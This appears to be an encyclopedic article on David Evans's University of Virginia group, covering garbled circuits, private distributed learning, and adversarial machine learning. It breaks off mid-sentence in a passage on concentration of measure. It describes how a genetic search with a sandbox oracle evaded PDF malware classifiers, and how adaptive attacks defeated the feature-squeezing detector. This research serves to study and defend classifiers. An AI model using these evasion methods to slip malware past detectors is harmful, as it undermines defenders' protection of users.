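# David Evans's research on adversarial machine learning at the University of Virginia

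## How a systems security and cryptography group came to study machine learning

David Evans is a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, where he leads a research group on security and privacy. According to his *Short Bio*, he earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees at MIT and has been on the Virginia faculty since 1999. For about fifteen years his group built tools for finding flaws in software, defences for servers and websites, and cryptographic protocols. Around 2015 it also took up adversarial machine learning, the study of how trained models fail under deliberate attack.

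Much of that work concerns classifiers, which are trained models that assign an input to one of several classes, such as malicious or benign. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input, without changing the model, until the model gets it wrong. An input made for this purpose is called an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or changes training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A 2021 University of Virginia article gives the example of a spam filter that learns to let the attacker's messages through. Inference attacks use a model to learn about its training data. Membership inference means working out whether a given record, such as one patient's file, was in that data. Distribution inference, also called property inference, means working out a property of the data as a whole, such as the share of women in a set of face photographs.

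The difficulty of each of these attacks depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A black-box attacker sees only a model's outputs, while a white-box attacker knows the whole model. The hardest test of a defence is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of that defence. "Adversary" is a neutral word in this field. In the University of Virginia article, Evans gives the example of the National Security Agency uncovering terrorists' messages, where the agency is the adversary because it defeats what the system's designers intended.

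### Security research before 2015

In early work on software flaws, Evans and Larochelle (2002) argued in *Improving Security Using Extensible Lightweight Static Analysis* that most attacks exploit well-known kinds of programming error, which persist because developers have no routine way of catching them. Their tool, Splint, examines C source code without running it and reports likely errors, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Splint can perform stronger checks if programmers annotate their code, according to the University of Virginia's *Splint* page.

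A checker of this kind helps only with errors it finds. In *N-Variant Systems* (2006), Cox, Evans and colleagues assumed that some errors would remain and tried to make them useless to an attacker. Their server runs two or more variants of the same program, sends every input to all of them, and stops when their behaviour diverges. In the simplest case, there are two variants, and every memory address valid in one is invalid in the other. Ordinary requests produce the same behaviour in both, but an attack that relies on a fixed address must fail in at least one, and the operating system catches the illegal access before the server returns any output. Earlier defences varied programs at random and relied on keeping the variation secret. This one works even if the attacker knows both variants completely, because no such attack works on both. The guarantee covers only the kinds of attack for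 which the designers built in a difference, and a detected attack may still shut the service down.

The group's web research attacked live systems from the outside. *SSOScan* (Zhou and Evans, 2014) tested websites that let visitors log in with a Facebook account. Of the 1,660 such sites among the 20,000 most popular in the United States, 345 had at least one of the five flaws it checks for. The scanner opens two test accounts on a site, Alice and Bob, then tries to log in as Alice from Bob's session by replaying a credential that Facebook issued to Alice for another site. A component that Zhou and Evans called an oracle checks whether the login worked by searching the resulting page for Alice's details. In the later work on classifiers, an oracle is whatever determines the true class of an input, such as running a file to see what it does.

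Cryptography was the largest of these lines of research in the years just before the group turned to machine learning. Secure multi-party computation methods let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. One such method, the garbled circuit, dates from the 1980s. The parties write the function as a circuit of logic gates. One party encrypts the table of each gate, and the other evaluates the circuit with keys that decrypt only the entries for the actual inputs. Most researchers had thought garbled circuits too slow to be of much use. In *Faster Secure Two-Party Computation Using Garbled Circuits*, Huang, Evans and colleagues (2011) ran circuits of more than a billion gates at roughly 10 microseconds a gate, or just under three hours for a billion gates.

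By 2015 the bottleneck was the amount of data that the parties had to send. The best practical schemes sent nothing for an XOR gate and three ciphertexts for an AND gate. Zahur, Rosulek and Evans (2015), in *Two Halves Make a Whole*, brought the three down to two. They noticed that an AND gate needs only one ciphertext if one of the parties knows one of its inputs. When both inputs a and b are secret, the party building the circuit picks a random bit r and uses the identity

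a AND b = (a AND r) XOR (a AND (r XOR b)).

The builder knows r, and the other party can safely learn r XOR b because r is random and hides b. Each half therefore needs only one ciphertext and the XOR needs none, which reduces traffic by up to a third. Zahur and his co-authors also proved that two ciphertexts is the minimum for a class of schemes that included every practical technique then known. In 2021, Rosulek and Roy's *Three Halves Make a Whole?* reduced this to about one and a half with a technique outside that class.

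### The turn in 2015

The earliest dated evidence of the group's interest in machine learning is *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, a poster by Xu, Qi and Evans at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2015. It started from the very high accuracy that other researchers were reporting for malware classifiers, 99.958% in one case. Such accuracy is measured on one set of test files and carries over to future files only if they resemble the training data. Once a classifier is in use, malware authors have a strong incentive to create files that don't. Xu, Qi and Evans therefore proposed evaluating a classifier by simulating an attacker who randomly changes a malicious file, keeps the most promising variants, and repeats the process.

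They took the idea from genetic programming, particularly GenProg, a tool that repairs software bugs by trying random changes. Westley Weimer, who co-created GenProg, had written a paper with Evans as early as 2008. Like SSOScan, the approach uses an automated attack on a system and an oracle to judge the outcome. In the poster's results, it defeated two PDF malware classifiers with all 50 files tried. The group released the full paper, with 500 files, on 21 December 2015 in the University of Virginia post *Evading Machine Learning Classifiers* (2015).

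Weilin Xu, who led this work, was a doctoral student from 2013 to 2019, and the University of Virginia group's list of students names the machine learning researcher Yanjun Qi as his co-adviser. His starting date does not show when he took up machine learning, so the poster is still better evidence of the timing. From September 2016 to August 2019, a National Science Foundation grant funded work on testing and hardening classifiers against adversaries, with Qi as principal investigator and Evans and Weimer as co-investigators.

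Evans judged machine learning by the standards of his older fields, cryptography and system security. At a workshop in September 2017, he compared them with adversarial machine learning in *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces*. He said that cryptographers require proofs and want a random guess to succeed with probability no more than 2⁻¹²⁸. For system security, he gave a figure of 2⁻³² and described proofs as common. He described proofs in adversarial machine learning as "rare!" and asked whether classifiers would ever be good enough for cryptographic standards to apply. Earlier that year, in *Classifiers under Attack*, he had argued that security classifiers fell short because they learn from past attacks, which often differ from harmless inputs in superficial ways that an attacker can easily change.

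Evans continued to work on cryptography alongside machine learning for more than three years. His *Publications* list includes the half-gates paper at a conference in April 2015, a few weeks before the poster. The symposium that hosted the poster also included a full paper by Zhou and Evans on scripts embedded in web pages. Papers on secure computation followed in 2016 and one on searchable encryption in July 2018. That December, Evans published a textbook on secure multi-party computation with Vladimir Kolesnikov and Mike Rosulek. Papers on machine learning make up most of the list only from 2019 onward.

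### Learning from data that the owners keep private

The group also came to machine learning separately through cryptography. With secure computation, several hospitals, for example, could train one model on all their patients' records without showing those records to one another. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Linear Regression on High-Dimensional Data* (Gascón, Schoppmann and colleagues, including Evans, 2016) presents a protocol that uses garbled circuits to fit linear models when each party holds different attributes of the same records.

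Training a model entirely inside a secure computation takes a lot of computing time. The group worked with Quanquan Gu, a machine learning researcher then at Virginia, on a faster method in which each data owner trains a model locally and only the combining of the models is done securely. Tian, Jayaraman and colleagues tested this in *Aggregating Private Sparse Learning Models Using Multi-Party Computation* (2016), using data from 920 heart disease patients at four hospitals. Simply averaging the local models got 32.9% of diagnoses wrong, because the training method biases every local model and averaging removes random error but not bias. Correcting for the bias lowered the error to 22.0%, compared with 20.8% for a model trained on the pooled data. Combining the models securely took under two seconds and did not reduce accuracy.

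One problem remained, and Tian and his co-authors acknowledged it. Secure computation hides the data while the parties are computing, but the finished model may itself give something away about the patients. Protection against that has to come from somewhere else, and the usual choice is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can change what an algorithm outputs. Take two data sets D and D′ that differ in a single record. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

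Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure, which is zero in the strictest version. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have a certain disease. One record can change this count by at most 1, so adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε gives the guarantee with δ = 0. At ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, so the published number is off by two patients on average. One patient's record can then change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. A result with a 10% chance without the record has a chance of between 6.1% and 16.5% with it, so anyone who reads the number learns little about that patient. At ε = 5 the factor is 148 and the guarantee is much weaker. Jayaraman and Evans later tested how much privacy such values give in practice.

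Noise makes a model less accurate, so the parties should add as little as possible. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues found in *Distributed Learning without Distress* (2018) that the amount needed depends on when the parties add it. If every party adds noise to its own model before sharing it, the average contains noise from all of them. The parties can instead average their models inside a secure computation and add noise once, before anyone sees the result.

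The amount of noise can also be small. Suppose m parties take part and the smallest dataset has n records. Let G be a bound on how steeply the training loss can change, and λ the strength of the penalty that keeps the model simple. Changing one record then moves one local model by at most 2G/(nλ). Since that model is one of m in the average, the average moves by at most 2G/(mnλ), and Laplace noise with scale 2G/(mnλε) gives ε-differential privacy. An earlier method by Manas Pathak and colleagues also added noise to a securely computed average, but did not divide the noise scale by m.

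The same reasoning applies if the parties train one model together. In each of T rounds, they combine their gradients (the directions in which each party's data would adjust the model) and add Gaussian noise. The table gives the noise for 100 parties with 500 records each, at ε = 0.5, λ = 0.01, G = 1 and T = 100. The gradient formulas are the simplified ones that Jayaraman and colleagues used for this comparison, which omit the δ term.

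| What the parties do | Noise scale | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average the models, add noise by Pathak's rule | 2G/(nλε) | 0.8 |
| Add noise to each model, then average | 2G/(√m·nλε) | 0.08 |
| Average the models securely, add noise once | 2G/(mnλε) | 0.008 |
| Add noise to each gradient, then average, every round | √(2T)·G/(√m·nε) | 0.00566 |
| Average the gradients securely, add noise once per round | √(2T)·G/(mnε) | 0.00057 |

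Averaging finished models takes a single secure computation, but it loses accuracy when each party has very little data. Sharing gradients avoids that loss but requires a secure computation in every round. In the main test, 1,000 parties each held 50 records of network traffic, and the task was to recognise denial-of-service attacks. With a total ε of 0.5, the gradient method came within about 0.0001 of the accuracy of a model with no privacy protection, and model averaging did about as well. Most alternatives were worse by orders of magnitude.

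The exception was an older method by Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal, which performed almost as well. A NIPS reviewer of *Distributed Learning without Distress* (2018) pointed out how similar the paper's gradient method was to theirs. The published paper has a good answer, which is that the older method needs a third party everyone trusts and uses the whole ε of 0.5 in every round, while the new method uses that amount over the entire training.

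The result is more limited than it appears from the accuracy figures. The proofs cover convex problems such as logistic regression, but not neural networks. Because n is the size of the smallest data set, one hospital with 50 records among others with 500 each makes the noise ten times larger for everyone. The threat model also assumes that participants follow the protocol and contribute genuine data, so it does not cover participants who poison the training.

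Bargav Jayaraman had worked on secure computation before he came to Virginia, where he intended to study security risks in machine learning. He told the University of Virginia that the open questions about privacy interested him because attackers can still extract sensitive data "even when computations themselves are secure". His dissertation was on inference attacks.

### Collaborators and centres

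Several faculty colleagues brought expertise that the security group lacked. Qi contributed machine learning to the work on evasion, and Gu contributed optimisation and statistics, first to private learning and later to studies of robustness. Mohammad Mahmoody, a theorist, contributed the mathematics behind the group's work on whether robust classifiers are possible. Yuan Tian co-advised Fnu Suya and worked with him on black-box attacks and poisoning. Yangfeng Ji brought expertise in language processing and co-advised Hannah Cyberey, whose earlier papers appeared under the name Hannah Chen.

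Doctoral students carried out most of the projects, and the University of Virginia's list of their dissertations closely tracks the group's change of subject. Xu (2019) used knowledge of the application, such as how PDF files work, to make models more robust. Xiao Zhang (2022) studied intrinsic robustness, the greatest robustness that any classifier in a given family could achieve on a given problem. Jayaraman, who finished later in 2022, analyzed what models leak, and Suya (2023) studied the limits of poisoning. Anshuman Suri (2024) had been using machine learning for other research when his team noticed that they could infer hidden properties from their models. He then moved to Evans's group and studied inference. Cyberey (2025) developed ways to audit language models.

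The group belongs to two centres funded by the National Science Foundation, both described on the group's home page. The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning studies the weaknesses of machine learning and ways to reduce them. It is led by the University of Wisconsin and also includes Stanford, UC Berkeley and UC San Diego. The AI Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation (ACTION), a larger group of universities led by UC Santa Barbara, works on protecting critical systems from sophisticated attacks.

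## Evading classifiers and detecting the attempt, 2015 to 2019

### How the PDF attack works

In the full paper on evading malware classifiers, which followed the 2015 poster, Xu and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who knows nothing about the classifier except roughly which features it uses. The attacker can submit many files and receives a score for how malicious each one looks. Both target classifiers, PDFrate and Hidost, judge a PDF by its internal structure, a tree of objects such as pages, fonts and scripts.

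The attack starts from a malicious PDF that the classifier catches. A program creates 48 variants by deleting objects at random, or by inserting or swapping in objects from harmless PDFs. Many of these changes break the malware, so the program needs both the classifier's score and an oracle, which checks whether each variant still works. The oracle is Cuckoo, a sandbox that opens each variant in a virtual machine with an old version of Adobe's PDF reader and records which internet hosts and addresses it tries to contact. A variant passes if these match the original's.

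The program then combines the two results into a fitness score. PDFrate scores run from 0 to 1, and a file above 0.5 counts as malicious, so for PDFrate

fitness(x) = 0.5 − score(x) if the malicious behaviour survives, and the lowest possible value if it does not.

A working variant with a score of 0.8 has a fitness of −0.3, and one with a score of 0.43 has a fitness of 0.07. Any positive fitness means the attack has succeeded. Until a variant succeeds, the program keeps the fittest ones and changes them again, for up to 20 rounds. It replaces broken variants with the original file or one of the best variants so far, because more random changes are very unlikely to repair them. It also takes changes that worked on one file and tries them on the next.

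The attack succeeded against both classifiers with all 500 files. On a single desktop PC, it took an average of 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 minutes for Hidost, mostly to run the sandbox. Hidost's failure was more surprising because its creators had designed it to resist evasion. In the strongest attack they could think of, the number of malicious files it missed had risen only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. For 388 of the 500 files, variants made to fool Hidost also fooled PDFrate, so an attacker could often beat PDFrate without any access to it. Variants made to fool PDFrate also fooled Hidost for only two files.

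The 500 files came from an archive of 10,980, and most of the others dropped out because the sandbox detected no network activity from them. Xu and his co-authors argued, it seems rightly, that this does not weaken the result, since real malware authors can build an oracle for whatever their own malware does. The selection process also produced a less noticed result that is at least as damaging to Hidost. Of 1,384 working malicious files, Hidost recognised only 502 before anyone had changed them to evade it, while PDFrate recognised 1,378. Hidost's creators had reported over 99.9% accuracy on their own test data.

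Xu and his co-authors blamed the classifiers' reliance on superficial features. Malware authors rarely put text in their PDFs, so most of the malicious training files contained no fonts, and PDFrate treated the absence of fonts as a sign of malware. One file's score fell from 0.998 to 0.43 while its malicious behaviour stayed the same, and the number of fonts mattered more than any other feature. They thought removing the weakest features would not be enough, because probably all the features of both classifiers were weak in this way. They recommended features that depend on what a file means or does, which an attacker can't easily change without breaking the malware.

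### Two quick fixes

An easier response is to lower the threshold. This would catch many of the variants already found, because the attack stops as soon as a variant scores below 0.5. It should also have little effect on accuracy, since PDFrate's creators had said that any threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 gives about the same accuracy. But the attacker can aim for the new threshold. In *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, a keynote talk at a security workshop in May 2018, Evans showed variants that the same search had found against a threshold of 0.25.

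The operator could also hide the score and tell users only whether the classifier accepts or rejects a file. Xu and his co-authors had thought that this might make their attack infeasible, because the search needs a way to measure its progress toward evasion. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) introduced EvadeHC, an attack that derives a measure of progress from the accept-or-reject answers. It evaded PDFrate and Hidost with every file in the test set and outperformed earlier attacks that used the scores.

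In the keynote, Evans joked that attacks suggest defences, but only ones that work against "a very particular instantiation of that attack". He wanted defences to start from a clear definition of the attacker's goals and capabilities, and called this the second oldest principle in security.

### Feature squeezing

The group's best-known defence was for images. An attacker usually changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, and researchers limit these changes with a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed under a chosen distance. (This ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy.) The L∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel, L2 is the Euclidean distance, and L0 is the number of pixels changed.

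In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) reasoned that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the excess. Their detector runs the same model on the original image and on one or more simplified copies. For a normal image, the predictions should be nearly the same. If they differ a lot, the detector rejects the image as adversarial.

One way to simplify an image is to reduce its bit depth, the number of bits that store each pixel's brightness. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, reducing the depth to i bits means multiplying each value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounding to a whole number, and dividing by 2ⁱ − 1 again. For 3 bits the multiplier is 7, so a pixel at 0.53 becomes 3.71, rounds to 4 and ends up at 4/7, or about 0.57. A pixel at 0.58 also ends up at 4/7, so if an attacker had moved the pixel from 0.53 to 0.58, squeezing would erase the change. But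 squeezing can enlarge an even smaller change. A pixel at 0.49 becomes 3.43 and ends up at 3/7, or about 0.43, so squeezing would more than triple a change from 0.53 to 0.49, because the two values lie on either side of a rounding boundary.

Bit-depth reduction works best against small changes to many pixels. It does little against L0 attacks, which make large changes to a few pixels. The detector therefore also uses median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. For colour images, the detector adds a third squeezer that averages similar patches from a wider area.

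The detector compares the model's predictions for an image and its squeezed copy by adding up the absolute differences in the probability of each class. If the model gives the original a 90% chance of being a 7 and a 10% chance of being a 1, and gives the squeezed copy 20% and 80%, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. The detector takes the highest score from any squeezer and compares it with a threshold. Xu and his co-authors set the threshold using only normal images, so that no more than 5% of them would exceed it. The model does not need to be retrained.

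They tested the detector against eleven attacks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They did not run every attack on every dataset.

| Dataset | Successful adversarial examples detected | False alarms on normal images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The detector's averages include some poor results. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 21% of successful adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method. This attack, one of the oldest and simplest, shifts every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increases the model's error. Xu and his co-authors suspected that it often evaded detection because it makes larger changes than more advanced attacks do.

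A 5% false alarm rate is also a bigger problem when attacks are rare. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, the CIFAR-10 detector would raise nearly 60 false alarms for each attack it caught. With false alarms limited to 1.3%, it detected 62% of successful adversarial examples. The main limitation is that the attackers in these tests knew everything about the model but did not know that the detector existed.

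### Attacks on the detector

An adaptive attacker has to both fool the model and keep the detector's score below the threshold. In 2017, Warren He, Nicholas Carlini and others published an attack that searches for images that do both. It adds a penalty for disagreement between the model's predictions on the original and squeezed images. Rounding gives the search no gradient to follow, so the attack restarts from several random points to improve the chance that one of the results still works after rounding. It takes about 20 seconds per MNIST image, roughly 60 times as long as the attack it builds on. Warren He and his co-authors reported that it succeeded on every image against an early version of the detector.

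Xu and colleagues ran this attack against their final MNIST detector, which had a much lower threshold. It succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong class would do, and on 44% or 24% when the attacker needed a particular class. They objected that the attack could change pixels without limit and often produced images that people could not recognise. When they clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, a common limit in research on MNIST, its success rate fell to 1% or less.

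This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the attack was designed to keep the L2 distance small, and clipping its output afterwards is not the same as searching for the best attack within the limit. The 68% is also suspicious. Carlini points out in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* that an attack with no limit on distortion should eventually reduce a model's accuracy to 0%. If it doesn't, the attack is probably too weak to measure the defence.

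Xu and his co-authors also tried making the detector unpredictable by choosing the rounding cutoff at random around 0.5. This reduced the unlimited attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. When the attacker prepared for three cutoffs at once, the rate rose to 47%, although the images became even more distorted.

An attacker didn't even have to take the squeezers into account. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, ran known attacks at stronger settings. One of these attacks, by Carlini and David Wagner, has a confidence setting that controls how confident the model must be in the wrong class. At 10, the value Xu and his co-authors had used, none of the attack's examples got past the MNIST detector. At 40, 87% did when any wrong class would do, and 97% or 100% when the attacker chose the class. On CIFAR-10, success reached 100% at a setting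 of 70. The likely reason is that a model that is very confident in the wrong answer gives the same answer for the squeezed copy, so the detector finds no disagreement.

It is less clear whether these attacks stayed within a fair limit on distortion. Sharma and Chen described the distortion in their best examples as visually minimal, but on MNIST the largest change to a pixel averaged 0.83, far above 0.3. The CIFAR-10 results are stronger evidence against the detector. An iterated version of the fast gradient method succeeded every time when any wrong class counted as a success, and the largest change averaged 0.07. That is about nine times the limit in the original tests, but still small.

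Many other defences of the period did worse. In his slides, Carlini describes a retest of 13 defences from a single machine learning conference in 2018, of which he and his colleagues broke seven. He names only one effective class of defence, adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels. His first practical advice is to perform an adaptive attack, and by that standard the 98% for MNIST is weak evidence that the detector is secure.

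### Two definitions of an adversarial example

By this time the group doubted the definition of an adversarial example that most of this research relied on. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) noted that feature squeezing easily countered the Carlini and Wagner attacks partly because the attacks changed images so little, the very quality researchers admired in them. They concluded that the formal definition needed rethinking. Evans (2018) made this the subject of his May keynote, and in its abstract he called the prevailing definitions "unlikely to be the right ones".

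Evans contrasted two definitions. In both, the attacker starts from an input x and looks for an input x′ that the classifier f assigns to the class t that the attacker wants. What differs is the second condition:

- Oracle definition: f(x′) = t and B(x′) = B(x), where B is the behaviour that matters.
- Distance definition: f(x′) = t and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε, where Δ is a simple distance such as L2 or L∞.

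The PDF attack fits the oracle definition because a variant can look completely different from the original file as long as it does the same thing when opened. Evans's oldest example was the Trojan horse, which the Trojans classified as a gift but which was really an invading army. He named the distance definition after Battista Biggio, lead author of a 2013 paper on evasion. This definition assumes that a small enough change never alters the true class. He counted six papers at the workshop that used the distance definition and three that used the oracle definition.

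One of Evans's three objections to the distance definition was that every model with boundaries between classes has adversarial examples in this sense, because an input close to a boundary needs only a tiny change to cross it. He said that with thousands of dimensions, all samples are near boundaries and near every class, although two-dimensional diagrams make such inputs look rare. Finding an adversarial example is therefore weak evidence that one model is worse than another.

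He also called the distance limit a very unnatural restriction on the attacker, because malware authors don't care how much of a file they change. In one of the group's PDF examples, the file grew from about 36 to 504 kilobytes. Finally, he objected that the definition gives all adversarial examples equal weight, although some mistakes do much more harm than others. The group later addressed this in work on cost-sensitive robustness.

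Researchers still use the distance definition, though it is a poor one for images, because a computer can calculate an L2 distance instantly. A better definition would use an image's true class, but researchers often can't compute that because it depends on human perception, which Xu and colleagues described as hard to model or test. Even for malware, where an oracle exists, the sandbox could check only about 1,000 files an hour.

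Evans used his own defence to show how a definition shapes research. If attackers can make only small changes, the obvious defence is to undo them, as squeezing does. His "feature squeezing conjecture" was that for every attack with a distance limit, some squeezer accurately detects its examples. He labelled the conjecture "vacuous" on the slide. It seems to let the defender choose the squeezer after seeing the attack, but in practice the attacker usually chooses last.

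### How good is good enough?

Near the end of the keynote, Evans returned to his comparison of attack odds in different fields. Carlini used the comparison in his own lecture, crediting Evans, and added the odds at which each field would consider a defence broken.

| Field | Attacker's chance of success | Broken at |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| System security | 2⁻³² | 2⁻²⁰ |
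| Machine learning | 2⁻¹ | 2⁰ |

A cryptographer would therefore worry about an attack that only doubled a negligible chance of success, while in machine learning a defence could count as successful if it stopped half of all attacks. Carlini concluded that the field was not yet where cryptography had been in the 1990s, and compared it to cryptography before Claude Shannon laid its mathematical foundations in the 1940s.

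Evans was a little more hopeful. Since the previous September, he had changed his entry for proofs in machine learning from "rare!" to "making progress?". He also responded to Ali Rahimi, a machine learning researcher who had compared the field to alchemy in a prize speech, by pointing out that alchemists had a testable goal, an established theory and methodical experiments. They were wrong and failed to make gold, but their work led to modern chemistry.

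### Public statements on AI risk

Evans gave his next keynote, which had a more alarming title, at a workshop on offensive security technologies in August 2018, according to the UVA Security Research Group's *Mutually Assured Destruction and the Impending AI Apocalypse* (2018). The abstract covered lessons from earlier arms races in security, how attackers and defenders might exploit asymmetries in AI, and concerns about misuse by "malicious individuals and powerful organizations". But Evans wrote afterwards that he had not managed to work out a talk to match the title and abstract, so the title is poor evidence that he expected an apocalypse.

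In a magazine article that October, quoted in the UVA Security Research Group's *Archive for the 'Talks' Category*, the reporter paraphrased researchers such as Evans as predicting a long arms race between attacks and countermeasures, which might reveal more about how machine learning works. The article also mentions work by Mainuddin Jonas, a doctoral student in the group, on how adversarial changes affect a neural network. The changes seemed to exploit many layers a little at a time, and the largest differences sometimes appeared only at the end.

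Evans's 2019 essay in Brink News, *AI Systems Are Complex and Fragile*, describes four key risks of AI: models learn accidental patterns, adversarial examples fool them, they reproduce bias in their training data, and they reveal private information from it. Evans uses the PDF classifiers as an example of the first risk, along with a model that seemed to distinguish wolves from dogs but had learned to recognise snow. He advises organisations to limit their trust in AI systems and to check whether something simpler would work as well. He gives the example of a model for predicting whether defendants would reoffend, which did no better than three rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences.

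Evans also gave a talk about work, "Jobs for Human Beings, 2029-2059", at an event on adult education in September 2019. The UVA Security Research Group's *Jobs for Humans, 2029-2059* describes the event as a fundraiser for an adult charter school in Washington. *David Evans' Talks* lists the talk under social justice, not artificial intelligence. In March 2022 he gave an expanded version and changed the dates in the title to 2032–2062, so that the period still began ten years ahead.

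## Limits on robustness and on data poisoning, 2018 to 2024

### Weighing attacks by harm and by cost

In his 2018 keynote, Evans had objected that the distance definition counts all adversarial examples equally. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) proposed weighting them by the harm they do. A malware author gains by making a malicious file look benign, but hardly anyone gains by making a benign file look malicious. The defender therefore fills in a cost matrix C, where C_jj′ is the harm done when an attacker gets the model to classify an input of class j as class j′.

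They built on a training method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that gives guarantees. For each image and each wrong class j′, it calculates a number J_j′. Whatever the attacker does within the perturbation budget, the true class will outscore j′ by at least J_j′. If that number is positive for every wrong class, no attack within the budget can succeed. Zhang and Evans added a penalty to the ordinary training loss, which for an image of class j depends on

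log(1 + Σ C_jj′ · e^(−J_j′)),

with the sum running over the wrong classes. A confusion that costs nothing drops out of the sum, so the network doesn't spend capacity on preventing it.

In one test on MNIST, the attacker wanted other digits to pass for a 1. A network trained for overall robustness left 198 of 8,865 images without a guarantee, while the cost-sensitive network left 12, with about the same accuracy on normal images. Across all the MNIST tasks, the share of images without a guarantee fell by roughly 30% to over 90%, and the drop was usually larger when few of the 90 possible confusions mattered. The method also works when some errors have higher costs than others. A test loosely modelled on cheque forgery assigned a cost of 64 to passing a 1 off as a 9 and a cost of 1 to passing it off as a 2, and the average cost per image fell from 2.2 to 0.9.

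At the time, such guarantees were feasible only for small networks and weak attackers. The CIFAR-10 baseline misclassified 32% of normal images, and its guarantees covered changes of only 2/255 per pixel, a quarter of the usual limit. Neither dataset comes with real costs, so the argument about malware remained untested.

Images also differ in how hard they are to attack. Researchers usually report the average number of queries that a black-box attack needs per image, but an attacker who wants any ten adversarial examples can look for the ten easiest images. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) measured how many queries this would take for an attacker who sees the target's confidence scores and has local models for the same task. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes an image that fools the local models and tries it on the target, which takes one query but often fails.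 In an optimisation attack, the attacker sends the target many slightly different images to work out how to change the pixels. The hybrid attack starts optimisation from failed transfers. On a normally trained MNIST model, this reduced the average from 1,610 queries to 282.

For the batch attack, Suya and colleagues ranked 1,000 images by how easily they could be made to fool the local models, and tried the easiest first. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, finding ten adversarial examples took 20.4 queries on average, compared with 24,054 in random order. Most of this saving comes from moving past difficult images, because the random-order attacker keeps working on each image until the attack succeeds or reaches a query limit. Trying one transfer per image in random order would have produced ten successes in about 101 queries, so the ranking contributed a factor of five. Still,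 the average number of queries per image is a poor guide to how many this attacker needs.

Good local models give an attacker a large advantage, but published comparisons of attacks often did not account for such differences. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by threat model: whether the attacker can query the target, how much information each answer gives, and how much data the attacker has and how good it is. They found that some attacks had beaten older ones only because the older ones had fewer resources. In one case, the published claim no longer held once the older attack also had local models.

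Suya and colleagues also studied services that return only the top few confidence scores. Their attack was the best so far for this setting, but it did worse than attacks that use only the predicted label. An attacker can ignore the scores, so this setting can't be harder than the label-only one. Attacks for it probably did worse because few people had worked on it. For transfer attacks, they recommended comparing success after equal running time. Researchers normally allow an equal number of iterations, which penalises attacks whose iterations are fast.

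### Concentration of measure

These results all depend on particular models and attacks. Evans and Xiao Zhang worked with Mahmoody and Saeed Mahloujifar, who was also at Virginia, to study whether any classifier could be robust. Several theorists had argued that adversarial examples are inevitable if the inputs have concentration of measure, meaning that every set of modest probability lies close to almost all points.

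Let μ be the distribution of inputs and E the error region, the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Let E_ε be E together with every point within distance ε of it. An attacker with budget ε can succeed on exactly the inputs in E_ε, because a small enough change takes any of them into E. The concentration function is

h(μ, α, ε) = inf{μ(E_ε) : μ(E) ≥ α},

the smallest probability that the expanded region can have if the error region has probability at least α. Mahloujifar, Dimitrios Diochnos and Mahmoody had proved that a classifier with error rate α has an adversarial risk of at least h(μ, α, ε), where adversarial risk is the probability that an attacker can succeed on a random input. The intrinsic robustness of all classifiers with at least that error rate is therefore 1 − h.

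The bound can be severe. Suppose inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and the error region is a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) with a probability of 5%. The boundary then lies 1.645 standard deviations from the centre. Expanding the region by ε moves the boundary ε towards the centre, so the region's probability becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) + ε), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. At ε = 1 this is Φ(−0.645), or 26%, and at ε = 3 it is Φ(1.355), or 91%. A typical input has length √784 = 28, so an attacker who can change inputs by about a tenth of their length succeeds about 90% of the time. No other classifier with 5% error does better, because the classical Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that no region of the same probability expands less than a half-space.

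Images are not Gaussian, and nobody knows their exact distribution. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated h from samples. They could not search every possible region, so for L∞ changes they considered only regions that consist of everything outside a set of T boxes. Their program groups the images in the most crowded parts of the training set into T clusters and draws a box around each. Everything outside the boxes is the error region. The crowded areas go inside the boxes because an error region next to one would take in many more images when expanded. Expanding the error region by ε shrinks each box by ε on every side, and the program counts the test images that are then outside the boxes. It varies the number of images it starts with to find the error region that contains the fewest images after expansion, while still containing a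 share α of the data before it.

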